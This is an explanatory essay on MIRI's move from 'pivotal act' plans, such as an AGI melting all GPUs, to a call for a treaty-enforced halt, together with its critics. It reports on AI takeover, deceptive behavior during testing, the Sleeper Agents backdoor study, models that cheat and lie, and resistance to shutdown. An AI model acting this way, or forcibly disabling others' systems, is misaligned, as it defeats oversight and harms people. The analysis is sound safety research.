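# From a pivotal act by aligned AI to a government-enforced halt on superintelligence development

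## Why the proponents think every AI project must be stopped

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) believe that if anyone builds an AI much more capable than humans with anything like today's methods, everyone on Earth will die. Their proposed remedy has changed much more than their account of this danger. Until about 2022 they hoped that one careful project would build a limited, well-controlled AI and use it to stop all the others, which they call a pivotal act. Since 2023 they have asked governments to halt the work worldwide, by force if necessary, and since 2025 MIRI staff have published draft treaties for such a halt. Both remedies are meant to prevent anyone, anywhere, from building such a system unsafely.

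### The people and their terms

The people now asking for a halt spent years trying to make smarter-than-human AI safe before they called for one. Yudkowsky founded MIRI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. The founders wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Yudkowsky later examined that assumption and decided it was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI began working on making such an AI safe, as its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, recounts in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024). MIRI spent most of the following two decades on technical research and on building a field around it. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed".

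In its introduction to Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), TIME magazine described him as a decision theorist whom many regard as a founder of the field. Soares is the president of MIRI and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky. He worked at Microsoft and Google before joining MIRI. MIRI's Technical Governance Team writes most of the policy papers. "The proponents" here means all of these people, so far as they share the account of the danger below.

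Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the governance team, gives the example of a drop-in replacement for any human remote worker. Superintelligence, or ASI, is an AI much more capable than the best humans at essentially every intellectual task. For treaty purposes, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) counts an AI as a superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because this definition includes the danger, it is less useful for arguing about whether the danger exists. The older texts often use "AGI" for systems that the newer ones would call superintelligent.

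Alignment means making an AI reliably pursue what its makers intend. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect failure, Yudkowsky writes that he would accept a powerful AGI that did its job with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. When he calls alignment too hard, he means that developers are on course to miss even this low standard.

A modern AI model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training run is the computation that adjusts them, often over months, until the model performs well on its data. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. An AI chip is a processor built to do vast numbers of these operations at once. NVIDIA's H100, often used for comparison, is rated at 989 trillion per second in the number format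 that Scher and colleagues use. They estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the rated speed, that would take one H100 almost 130 years, or a thousand of them about seven weeks. Real runs fall well short of the rated speed, so developers at the frontier use thousands of expensive chips, and governments have at least some hope of finding them.

### The argument in four steps

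1. Present methods give developers no reliable control over an AI's goals.
2. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone.
3. Nobody would get a second try.
4. One careless project anywhere therefore undoes everyone else's care.

Engineers write the training procedure, and the procedure sets the AI's weights. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, explains that the result is more opaque than ordinary software because nobody can look at 500 billion numbers and work out what behavior they encode. It is less obvious why such a system would have goals. Yudkowsky and Soares mean goals in the thin sense in which the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win. It lays traps, defends its pieces and changes its plan when an opponent blocks it, all without feelings. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to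 the argument, treats this persistence as nearly the same thing as the ability to finish long tasks in a world full of surprises. Companies want AIs that finish long tasks, so the argument concludes that they will get persistent ones.

The proponents argue that developers cannot choose which goals an AI will persistently pursue, because training rewards observable behavior and many different goals can produce the same good behavior during training. Their standard illustration is natural selection, which favored only the passing on of genes but produced humans who crave sugar and fat and invented junk food. They also have some evidence from AI systems. MIRI cites the "Sleeper Agents" experiment of January 2024, in which the AI company Anthropic gave a model secret instructions during training and the model kept them secret when evaluators tested it. Because the researchers planted the instructions,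 the experiment shows that a model can carry a hidden aim through testing, but not whether ordinary training would produce one. Scher and colleagues cite behavior closer to normal use, noting that current models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. This is decent evidence that developers' control is imperfect, but weaker evidence that a superintelligence would pursue goals incompatible with human survival.

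The proponents argue that an AI with almost any goal would do better with more resources and more control, an idea philosophers and AI researchers call instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to drivers who stop for fuel wherever they are going. An AI could have reason to harm humans without hating them, because they depend on land, air, food and sunlight that it could put to other uses, and because they might switch it off or build a rival. MIRI adds that even an AI with nothing to fear from humans could make the planet uninhabitable with the waste heat of its industry.

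MIRI argues separately that the AI would win. It asks readers to picture, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people do, getting through about two centuries of thought every week. MIRI concedes that experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks. But it argues that a fast enough mind would rely heavily on simulation, as designers of space probes do because they can test so little, and would favor tiny machines or engineered microbes because those are quick to build and test. This seems to me the least tested part of the argument.

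Nobody has measured how much new technology thought alone can yield.

Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures. Yudkowsky argues that this stops working at the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs an AI capable of killing everyone. Developers can study and correct a misaligned system below that level, but a serious mistake at or above it would leave no one alive to correct it. Tests on weaker systems are less useful than they seem, because some problems only arise at higher capability and because an AI that meant to seize power would have good reason to behave until it could. MIRI compares such tests to judging a candidate for high office by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. Yudkowsky does not think alignment is impossible. He guesses that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build an aligned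 superintelligence in about six months, but he objects that developers now have to succeed on the first try and in limited time.

The time available to prevent a catastrophe depends on how soon other developers catch up with the leader. In *AGI Ruin* Yudkowsky estimates that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five more will be able to. He does not show how he derived these numbers, but the capability would spread because chips are widespread and algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. A laboratory does not stop this spread by refusing to build a dangerous AI or by building only a weak one. Yudkowsky compares the weak AI to a sponge, which is very safe but would not prevent Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months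 later.

The same reasoning applies to countries. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced a halt elsewhere, they think another developer would catch up, probably in a couple of years. They base these estimates on comparisons of models in 2025 and admit that nobody knows how far the most advanced models then were from superintelligence. MIRI also thinks it would not help for the "right" country to get there first, because whoever builds a misaligned superintelligence does not control it and dies along with everyone else.

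In the fourth step, Barnett and Scher also assume that defense will often lose to AI-assisted attack, and their main example is biological weapons. If well-behaved AIs could shield the world from a badly behaved one, a careless project would be only a serious nuisance. They list this assumption among the points on which readers may disagree with them.

### What one laboratory's caution is worth

Suppose ten projects each build a superintelligence, and each runs an independent 5% risk of killing everyone. The chance that all ten go well is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance of at least one disaster. For $n$ projects with a risk of $p$ each, the formula is

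$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If one of the ten projects makes its system perfectly safe, the total risk falls from 40% to 37%. If all ten halve their risk, the total falls to 22%, but ten more projects at the same halved risk bring it back to 40%.

The calculation assumes that the projects' risks are independent. If all ten used the same alignment method, and it worked or failed for all of them, the total risk would stay near 5%. The calculation also uses a far lower risk than the proponents do. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response, and if a single project carried a risk close to that, the first one would probably be enough to cause extinction. The calculation is more useful to people who are fairly hopeful about each project on its own.

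Scher and colleagues make a case for a treaty that can hold even for readers who find the 90% figure absurd. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. They argue that accepting even a 10% risk would be wholly out of line with how governments treat other dangers, since the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely.

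A laboratory's safety work reduces only the risk from that laboratory. To protect people from other laboratories, it would have to produce something that stops them, or an outside authority would have to stop them.

### Who rejects the premises

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, deny both that developers lack control and that they get only one try. (This Barnett is not MIRI's Peter Barnett.) In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) they complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables instead of experiments, and that the misbehavior they cite, such as blackmail and flattery, looks human rather than alien. They also reject the comparison with evolution, because natural selection can adjust only a genome, which holds little of what a brain learns, while training adjusts every weight directly, so the result should follow the training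 much more closely. They see no sharp divide between harmless and lethal AIs. Microsoft, they argue, is hard to shut down but cannot take over the world, and AIs will pass through a similar middle range in which developers can find and fix faults. Kraus, who is more sympathetic to Yudkowsky and Soares, doubts that a takeover would succeed, because better security and cheap AI monitors might prevent one and billions of other AI agents might oppose it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side either, and that an AI that is safe to test is in a different situation from one that could win. Kraus thinks neither side is entitled to much confidence, and grants that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

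### The main texts

- December 2017: MIRI (2017), in a fundraising post, describes its hoped-for route to safety, in which a careful project builds an aligned AGI with the bare minimum of capabilities needed to end the immediate danger.
- June 2022: Yudkowsky publishes *AGI Ruin*, which argues that such an AI is necessary and that nobody is on course to build it.
- March 2023: Yudkowsky calls in TIME for an indefinite worldwide stop to large training runs.
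- January 2024: Bourgon announces that MIRI will put policy and communications ahead of research.
- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the argument for a general audience.
- November 2025: Scher and colleagues publish the full draft of an international agreement.

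## How an aligned AI was meant to stop every other project

Until about 2022, the proponents' remedy was the pivotal act, in which a limited AI would stop every other AI project. They defined the term narrowly because they expected people to apply it too broadly.

### What counts as a pivotal act

Yudkowsky wrote much of Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment. Its entry *Pivotal act* defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later, and an existential catastrophe as an event that will make a large negative difference over the same span. Researchers used to call both pivotal, which left them without a separate word for the good kind. By late 2021 they had narrowed the term to good events that decisively settle the outcome or drastically improve the odds.

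The billion-year standard in the definition of a pivotal act is meant to exclude things that are merely useful. Arbital calls the definition "guarded" because people will have reasons to widen it. Suppose a funder who fears extinction offers grants for "AI safety". A researcher may prefer to write about robotic trucks putting drivers out of work, because that paper is much easier to finish than one on controlling something smarter than yourself. If the funder objects, the researcher can argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Every link might hold, but truckers' jobs are only one of a great many influences on relations between states. Arbital considers an argument strained when the benefit has to pass through an intermediate factor that many other things also affect.

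Arbital's example of a pivotal act involves a limited AI that can build a machine for scanning human brains and running them as software. Its operators copy fifty researchers and run the copies ten thousand times faster than normal, so that a century of thought takes less than four days. The copies might still fail to solve alignment, so the world would not yet be safe. This still counts as a pivotal act because the copies would not exist without the AI, and because researchers who had been racing everyone else would have almost unlimited time to check their work.

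In an analogy for what counts as pivotal, the aces in a deck of cards are superintelligences, red for good ones and black for catastrophic ones, and the dealer keeps dealing until an ace turns up or some other card stops the game. A voice assistant or a chess program is a low card, which leaves the aces in the deck. This answers the argument people sometimes make that companies will not build general AI because they want to sell voice assistants. A joker that permanently kept the aces from coming up would matter enormously, for better or worse. So would a card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red, even though the dealing would go on. A card that improved even odds of a red ace by a single percentage point would be well worth having, but Arbital would not call it pivotal. The entry gives no numerical cutoff between these cases, and it defends sorting them qualitatively by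 arguing that nobody can put solid numbers on the alternatives.

Arbital's list of possible pivotal acts is short. One is to enhance human intelligence until the best enhanced people are clearly smarter than anyone alive today. The rest need a limited AGI, which could upload researchers, prevent anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence, or build nanotechnology (machinery that works at the scale of molecules) that leads directly to one of these. The list excludes curing cancer, making a billion dollars, and proving the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Arbital counts a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline case. The treaties that MIRI staff have drafted since 2025, which would set up worldwide monitoring of AI without a world government, would presumably be borderline too.

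Anyone who wants to build a limited AI therefore has to find a pivotal act such that an AI able to do it, and not much else, is far safer to build than an unrestricted one. It is easy to build a system that is safe but can't stop other AI projects, such as Google Maps.

### Reasoning backward from a good future

In a fundraising post of December 2017, MIRI (2017) fitted this idea into a longer chain. The staff began with the outcome they wanted, asked for the likeliest way it could come about, and repeated the question until they reached something people could do at once:

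1. Humanity reaches a good long-run future. Nobody can yet describe it with confidence, and anyone who rushed to lock in one vision of it would probably make catastrophic mistakes.
2. Before that comes a stable period, in which people have time to improve their judgment and to solve the full alignment problem for AGIs that act on their own.
3. Before the stable period, something ends the acute risk period, the time during which some project could destroy the world by building misaligned AGI.
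4. What ends it is a new technology.
5. AGI develops that technology. MIRI expected AGI to arrive before anything else that could do the job, and thought a project might safely automate a fairly small set of concrete science and engineering tasks.
6. The system that does this is a minimal aligned AGI, with only the capabilities it needs to end the acute risk period.
7. A "strategically adequate" project builds it. The project has a large enough lead to spend a substantial amount of time on safety, and its developers understand in detail how their system works.
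8. Leading developers have already steered toward kinds of AGI that are relatively easy to understand and align.

MIRI wanted developers to over-engineer a "minimal aligned" system for safety and keep its capabilities to the bare minimum, because each extra capability makes alignment harder. It added a note to clarify this after some readers took the phrase to mean "minimally aligned", as though developers should do as little safety work as they could get away with.

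Step 7 requires far more understanding than developers of large models have today. MIRI wanted developers to be able to explain which problem each part of their system's AGI-grade computation was working on, and why the parts together were both safe and effective. Security professionals can explain well-built software this way. Developers would also have to reject any change that made such an explanation impossible. The industry instead built its most capable systems out of billions of weights that nobody can read. MIRI had warned in step 8 that developers could not align most kinds of AGI after the fact without delays of several years.

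MIRI called the chain the "mainline" success scenario, meaning the likeliest story of how things go well. It was not a plan for MIRI to build AGI itself, though some readers took it for one. MIRI was spending about $1.9 million a year and hoped to hire around ten researchers and engineers over the next two years, which would still have left it too small to compete with other developers. Its research addressed only step 8, and it planned to share what it learned with the leading developers.

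The chain describes the most probable route among the futures in which humanity succeeds, but even that route could be very unlikely. MIRI thought that less likely routes deserved some resources too. It said that no existing project met all the conditions in step 7, though it saw ways that one might later meet them.

### The project that would have to do it

Yudkowsky described such a project in more detail in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. He wrote the document in November 2017 for an AI researcher who had asked what a good project would look like, and MIRI staff released it years later. He graded performance on each of six requirements, starting from "token". The table gives the level he considered adequate.

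| Requirement | What an adequate project has |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in charge, including the board, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is. The board accepts that technical leaders may stand ready to erase the disks if it ever decides to release the AI to the public. |
| Research closure | Everyone agrees to keep discoveries secret, and staff see only what they need for their own work. |
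| Strong operational security | A major government could not quietly steal the code without an unusual effort. Staff pass screening like that for a security clearance, and the code runs in a guarded room with no outside connection. |
| Common good commitment | Leaders commit themselves to preserving human values and the rights of all sentient beings, and above all to doing no great harm with their own hands. |
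| Alignment mindset | A technical leader who can invent new safety measures has almost unlimited authority, and the project aims for the AGI that does the least dangerous thinking sufficient for the job. |
| Requisite resources | The project can get things done two years before anyone else. |

Merging with another project does not help a project that falls short. Yudkowsky expected a secretive team that merged with a looser one to end up as a closed group inside an open organization. In 2017 he saw "literally zero projects" that a researcher who cared about the common good could join. DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, came closest on resources, and he guessed that it might have a chance if it also closed its research, tightened its security and somehow acquired the right attitude to alignment. He considered OpenAI further behind in several respects. The top level of his scale for resources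 was a single global project with ten extra years for safety, which he called unrealistic and advised people not to attempt.

Yudkowsky considered alignment mindset the hardest requirement. People who lack this kind of caution cannot recognize it in others, so a rich person or a government that starts a new AI project will, by default, choose the wrong leaders. He knew of no written instructions that would fix this. As of 2017, he wrote, success essentially required trusting him or Soares. He would not totally rule out a project under Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, but thought Christiano's scheme far too costly. If most outsiders cannot tell good judgment about alignment from bad, they also cannot check whether Yudkowsky's is good.

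The commitment to the common good matters because of what comes after the pivotal act. Yudkowsky assumed that the first AGI would be far weaker than a superintelligence, because its makers would have sacrificed capability to keep it understandable. It could not defend the world against an unrestricted superintelligence. Light monitoring of other AGI projects would not be enough, because any of them might create such a system by removing too many restrictions. The operators would have to watch the other projects so closely that it would be simpler and safer to run any new task on the original AGI. Anyone who wanted to upload people, enhance human intelligence or build a better AGI would then need the consent of whoever controlled the first one. Yudkowsky thought this central veto would remain even if other groups ran their own AGIs under tight supervision.

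He considered this dangerous because the loss could be permanent if the people in command refused the wrong thing. His example was a future in which almost all minds are software and have no civil rights, because somebody on Earth decided or voted that they were not real people. He thought this future was plausibly much worse than extinction. The pivotal act he then imagined would have given a small group a lasting monopoly, and the result would have depended heavily on their character.

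### A two-year lead and a one-year wait

Yudkowsky thought the leading project would unavoidably spend at least a year with a system that nobody could yet align, even for the smallest act that would stop every other project. During that time, anyone with the code could remove the system's safeguards, run it at full power and destroy the world. Only a careful project would have to wait, because a careless one would not be trying to align its system.

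Start the clock on the day the leader first has such a system. If the next project will reach the same point $L$ months later, and the leader has to wait $U$ months before it can align the system for a pivotal act, the time left to do it is

$$M = L - U$$

If the project has a 24-month lead and must wait 12 months, it has 12 months to align the system and carry out the act. If the wait is 18 months, it has six. A lead of exactly one year, the minimum required in the document's opening summary, would leave no time even with a 12-month wait.

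A leak reduces $L$. If thieves copy the code on the first day, they can remove the safeguards that afternoon, so $L$ is zero and the margin is minus 12 months. If they instead take information good enough to rebuild the code within a year, which Yudkowsky's security requirement specifically rules out, $L$ is 12 and the rival is ready on the earliest day the leader could be. Yudkowsky also expected that key ideas from the project would let others build a world-destroying AGI with a tenth of the labor, which would increase the number of groups able to try. If the code reached several intelligence agencies, at least one government would probably misjudge the danger, and each would fear what the others might do with it.

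Yudkowsky later allowed for even less time. In an online debate in September 2021, he told Richard Ngo, an AI researcher more hopeful about alignment, that in the best case only a very few developers would have AGI for between three months and two years. If that period lasts three months and the wait is still one year, the margin is minus nine months. Scher and colleagues more recently guessed that the nearest Chinese company could catch up with a paused United States in around six months, which would make the margin minus six months.

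These calculations are no more reliable than the one-year wait, a figure Yudkowsky did not derive. They also assume that the first careless rival able to destroy the world will soon do so. Still, they help explain why half of his six requirements are about who can get the code.

### "Melt all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to have an AGI build microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the open air and melt all the world's GPUs. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips on which developers train most AI models. He never proposed carrying out this plan, and he has called it unrealistic because the operators would have to align the AI on a great many details, such as how the machines would find every GPU on Earth without harming people or vital infrastructure.

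Yudkowsky uses melting all GPUs as a stand-in to indicate how much power a pivotal act would take, though he calls it a mild overestimate. He told Ngo that he had another act in mind that would be easier to align, but that it was also outside the Overton window, the range of ideas people will discuss as respectable policy. Using a stand-in, he can discuss the power required and truthfully tell anyone who is outraged that he does not plan to do it. He also uses it to test alignment proposals, by asking whether they could align a system able to shut down all the GPUs in the world. He finds that many either produce a system too weak to do that or do not work on one strong enough.

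Nobody else can check the estimate, so readers have to take Yudkowsky's word that the real act needs only slightly less power than the imaginary one. If it needed much less, his case that every pivotal act requires a dangerous AI would be weaker. Some people who accept his general argument prefer a gentler candidate, in which an AGI uploads the best available thinkers and thousands of fast copies of them monitor AI projects, stepping in locally before anything dangerous happens. Yudkowsky admitted that, even if alignment were solved, he did not see how any existing laboratory or government would knowingly go along with a pivotal act.

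The example also assumes that the AI is corrigible, which means that it lets its operators correct it and switch it off. An AI that melts GPUs and then stops does not need to share human values. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* favors teaching an AI what people value instead, and replaces "pivotal act" with "AI defense system", a term that leaves open what form the defense would take. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2017 document argued for this route because an agent's goals may have a short mathematical description, whereas "without undesirable side effects" hides a great deal of complexity. Yudkowsky replied that humans have no such tidy set of goals to copy. He thought that working out what they would want in situations far beyond their experience would be much harder than training an AI to accept correction.

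Yet in *AGI Ruin* he describes corrigibility as unworkable too, though less so, because almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being switched off. MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would allow its own shutdown without trying to cause it. So the minimal AGI at the center of the 2017 chain depended on a property that its proposers did not know how to produce.

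### Why the proponents think a weak AI could not do it

Most of these difficulties would disappear if an AI could stop the other projects while being too weak to hurt anyone. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that no such "pivotal weak act" exists. On a single scale of AI capability, let $D$ be the level above which a misaligned AI could kill everyone, and $P$ the level at which an AI could carry out a pivotal act. A pivotal weak act is possible only if $P$ is lower than $D$.

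His argument that it is higher starts from the fact that people cannot stop every AI project by themselves today, because the developers they would have to stop are unwilling and about as capable as they are. The AI must therefore find a plan that people could not have found, and people cannot fully check that plan because it relies on things the AI has worked out about the world and they have not. Its makers could not have trained it on the act by trial and error, since nobody gets a thousand attempts at burning all GPUs, so it has to apply skills learned in safe exercises to an unfamiliar and dangerous setting. An AI able to do that will be able to do much else. Yudkowsky compares hoping to confine the AI to this one act with hoping to build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones.

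According to this argument, an AI weak enough to be safe without alignment could not stop the other projects, so its makers would have to align a stronger one before using it to stop them. Andrew Critch quotes the passage as correct in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), although he objects to planning for pivotal acts at all.

The argument is suggestive but not conclusive. It shows that the AI must have knowledge that people lack, but not that this knowledge is dangerous. Chess programs contain knowledge of chess that no grandmaster has, and it is harmless. An AI's ability also varies from skill to skill. AI companies spend billions of dollars training models in particular skills, and a model improves much faster at those skills than at others, so an AI could be superhuman at one useful thing and harmless at the rest. Defenders of Yudkowsky's view reply that the large gains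 between generations of models are broad, and that models trained to be good software engineers have also become good lawyers.

Yudkowsky is confident that no weak pivotal act exists, partly because people had looked for one for years without success. Arbital more openly allows that some reader might think of a spectacularly clever one tomorrow. A single good example would refute him, and people have proposed several candidates.

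### Proposed counterexamples

The safest candidate is an AI that only proves theorems. Arbital describes an extreme version in which the operators choose the theorems in advance and a machine checks each proof and then discards it, so the operators learn only that a proof exists. But nobody knows of a theorem that would let them stop Facebook's laboratory if they learned it was true. When Ngo raised a less restricted version, Yudkowsky said that if such an AI could perform a pivotal act, building it would immediately become the obvious line of research to pursue. He granted that a machine might prove one very hard theorem by memory and search, without deep thought. If aliens had promised an aligned superintelligence in exchange for that proof, this might have been a way to survive. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and nobody has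 been killed as a result, so a theorem prover can evidently stay below $D$, but it seems to stay below $P$ as well.

Ngo had first suggested an AI that makes progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky thought this more dangerous than designing nanotechnology, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He argued that if developers could make such an AI safe, they could make some other pivotal act safe first, with less alignment skill.

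In a variant of this plan, people keep the AI in a box and ask it for a textbook on alignment as good as ten of the world's best mathematicians could write in twenty years. Human experts then check the textbook, which works only if they can catch deliberate errors by an author smarter than they are. A computer can verify each step of a mathematical proof, but nobody has a comparable check for the claim that a superintelligence will behave well. Developers now train models on pieces of safety work with checkable answers, such as spotting when another model cheats on a task. This does help, but it is less clear that such pieces add up to a solution to a problem whose answer nobody can grade.

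In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether narrow systems could do pivotal science. Ngo expected people to find ever cleverer ways of combining programs like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, and thought such combinations might gradually take over more of the work. Yudkowsky answered that AlphaFold does only a small part of what designing nanotechnology would take, and that the rest is inventing new concepts in areas where real tests are expensive and training examples scarce. He asked why a system that could do this would fail to notice that the world contains humans, or to notice itself. Ngo found this fairly persuasive. Yudkowsky could not absolutely rule out a machine that did science by thinking ten thousand shallow thoughts a minute, but it would have surprised him. He largely did not expect a "GPT-5", which he pictured as a bigger and longer-trained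 version of OpenAI's GPT-3, to write correct new science papers.

That expectation has held up poorly, at least in mathematics. The later models were also trained in other ways, so they are not quite what Yudkowsky was picturing. But if their thinking counts as shallow, then shallow thinking can do much more than he supposed, and might be enough for some pivotal act. If it counts as deep, then many people have been using deep-thinking systems for some time without being killed by them. However, Yudkowsky said in the same conversation that he expected mathematics to be easier for AI than nanotechnology, and his argument depends on nanotechnology.

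One online proposal gives up precision instead of power. It argues that destroying GPUs along with many other things might be easier than melting only the GPUs, and suggests using microbes that eat metal. Readers who knew more chemistry replied that known microbes corrode steel by a fraction of a millimeter a year, and that creating a strain able to consume every metal everywhere is far beyond anyone's ability. Such a strain would also end industrial civilization and kill a large part of humanity, though a few people might survive.

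In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to *AGI Ruin*, Christiano agreed that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity but denied that survival depends on any single act. He argued that aligned AIs could speed up alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and use up the opportunities that a misaligned AI would otherwise exploit to gain power. Yudkowsky's usual answer to such suggestions is that some laboratory would still destroy the world six months later. Under Arbital's definition, these contributions are not pivotal because each only adds to a large pool. That definition doesn't settle whether enough of them together would work, and neither can a search limited to single acts.

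The last candidate is an act that needs no AI. Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021 that if people could stop the other projects without a superintelligence, they could do it right now, but that apparently no such act existed. *AGI Ruin* allows for one in principle, since he wrote there that restraint by the leading developers only delays the disaster unless progress in both chips and algorithms stops worldwide.

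Ngo had already suggested that tracking and restricting computing power looked promising, now that AI developers needed so much of it. Before modern AI, he said, people thought algorithms mattered far more than computing power, and international limits on computing power seemed a much less obvious option. Yudkowsky replied that treaties against biological weapons had failed. Carl Shulman, a researcher following the conversation, answered that those treaties had no provisions for verification, and that the nuclear and chemical treaties, which did have them, had worked.

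## Objections to planning for a pivotal act

A careful project that aligned a limited AGI and could use it to stop everyone else would have spent years preparing to disable other people's computers. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued in April 2022 that such preparation does harm even if the project never carries out the pivotal act. Other critics asked what governments would do to the people responsible, and whether the act would gain as much time as its planners hoped.

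### What the plan does before anyone carries it out

Critch objected to a narrower set of plans than Arbital's definition of a pivotal act covers. He criticized AI developers who intend to use an aligned AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force. By force he meant anything that violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. Hacking into competitors' systems and wiping their data would count, as would sending tiny robots to destroy chips without hurting anyone. He also included AI-written media campaigns to get rivals shut down legally, and demonstrations of power followed by an ultimatum.

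A project planning a pivotal act runs into trouble as soon as it hires, because it needs staff who will at least tolerate a hostile stance toward the rest of the world. Other institutions will notice that stance and stop cooperating with the project. As the team grows, its members no longer all know each other, people move between companies, and a new colleague who questions the plan starts to look like a defector. In his June 2022 sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch describes a chief executive's worry that developers willing to break into other companies for the greater good might one day leave with the AI on a thumb drive and use it against their own employer. If the team does get hold of a powerful system, it will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can shut it down or defend themselves.

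People who leave the project also take their knowledge of the plan with them. Rivals who hear of it have reason to fear for their property, and for their lives if the sabotage goes wrong, so they hurry to build AGI first. This shortens the lead the plan depends on. Under Yudkowsky's 2017 assumptions, a project with a 24-month lead and a 12-month wait has 12 months to spare. If fear of the project makes its nearest rival six months faster, the project has only six months to spare.

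Critch had no actual case to study. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously wanted AGI developers to shut each other down, and others who joked about melting chip factories in a way that outsiders might take literally. But he was relieved to find that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not seem to think this way. His predictions about morale inside such a team are therefore guesses. His prediction about racing is less speculative, because it only requires companies and states to respond to a threat as they usually do.

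Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes often about AI risk, agreed that nobody should found a company in order to commit a pivotal act. But he proposed a norm that good people who happen to have an AI able to stop all the others should use it to do so. Anyone in that position would have learned that AGI had arrived, that other developers were probably close behind, and that regulation had failed to stop even their own team. Alexander did not expect the norm to make a race worse, because good teams should be equally happy for any other good team to act, and bad teams would ignore norms anyway.

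This addresses the hiring problem fairly well. It does less to reduce fear, because a rival has little reason to distinguish a laboratory that plans to disable it from one that would do so if the chance arose. Laboratories would also have to agree on which of them were the good ones.

### Who should do the stopping

Critch had heard the same argument for pivotal acts from dozens of people, and he thought it had an obvious flaw. It runs as follows:

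1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it extremely carefully.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that causes extinction.
3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware.

Critch accepts the first premise, and he accepts the second if "the group allows" is changed to "the world allows". The conclusion then no longer follows, because somebody other than the first group could do the stopping. He expected a company to develop other surprising systems before it reached AGI. It could show these to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible, and those outsiders could help bring in regulation. Critch wanted humanity to have emergency devices that disable hardware with an electromagnetic pulse, for use against an escaped AGI or an irresponsible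 nation, but he did not want AGI developers to plan to build them.

In the sequel, Critch named this distinction. A pivotal outcome is a large change that makes humanity safer. It is a pivotal act if a single person, institution or AI brings it about, and a pivotal process if many institutions each bring about a part. His example is an "AI immune system", made up of a much more secure internet and a network of pulse emitters that shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. One laboratory could impose all of this on the world, or several states and companies could design the emitters and install them in different jurisdictions. Critch considers the second route safer because it changes the world piece by piece, and easier because it does not keep alarming people, though he does not predict that it will succeed.

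Replying to the April post, Yudkowsky called Critch's emergency devices "obviously impossible in real life" and told him to get gain-of-function research banned first, which he said should be vastly simpler. In this research, virologists study viruses by altering them in ways that can make them more contagious or more deadly. Yudkowsky said he would change how he spoke of pivotal acts if Critch got the devices built. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, added that the world had not banned gain-of-function research despite plenty of ideas for regulating it and plenty of frightening demonstrations, even though everyone understands what a plague is and nobody stands to make a fortune from the research. He asked why governments that had failed at this would succeed with AI, where the dangers are harder to see and the profits are enormous.

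The question is a good one, but it rests on a single comparison between AI and dangerous viruses. One reply was that viruses threaten people more than states, and COVID-19 arguably left governments stronger, whereas a sufficiently capable AI could overthrow them. In late 2022 the United States also began denying China the chips used to train advanced AI, a costly measure with no counterpart in virology. This showed that a government could take AI seriously, although the aim was to stay ahead of a rival rather than to stop everyone.

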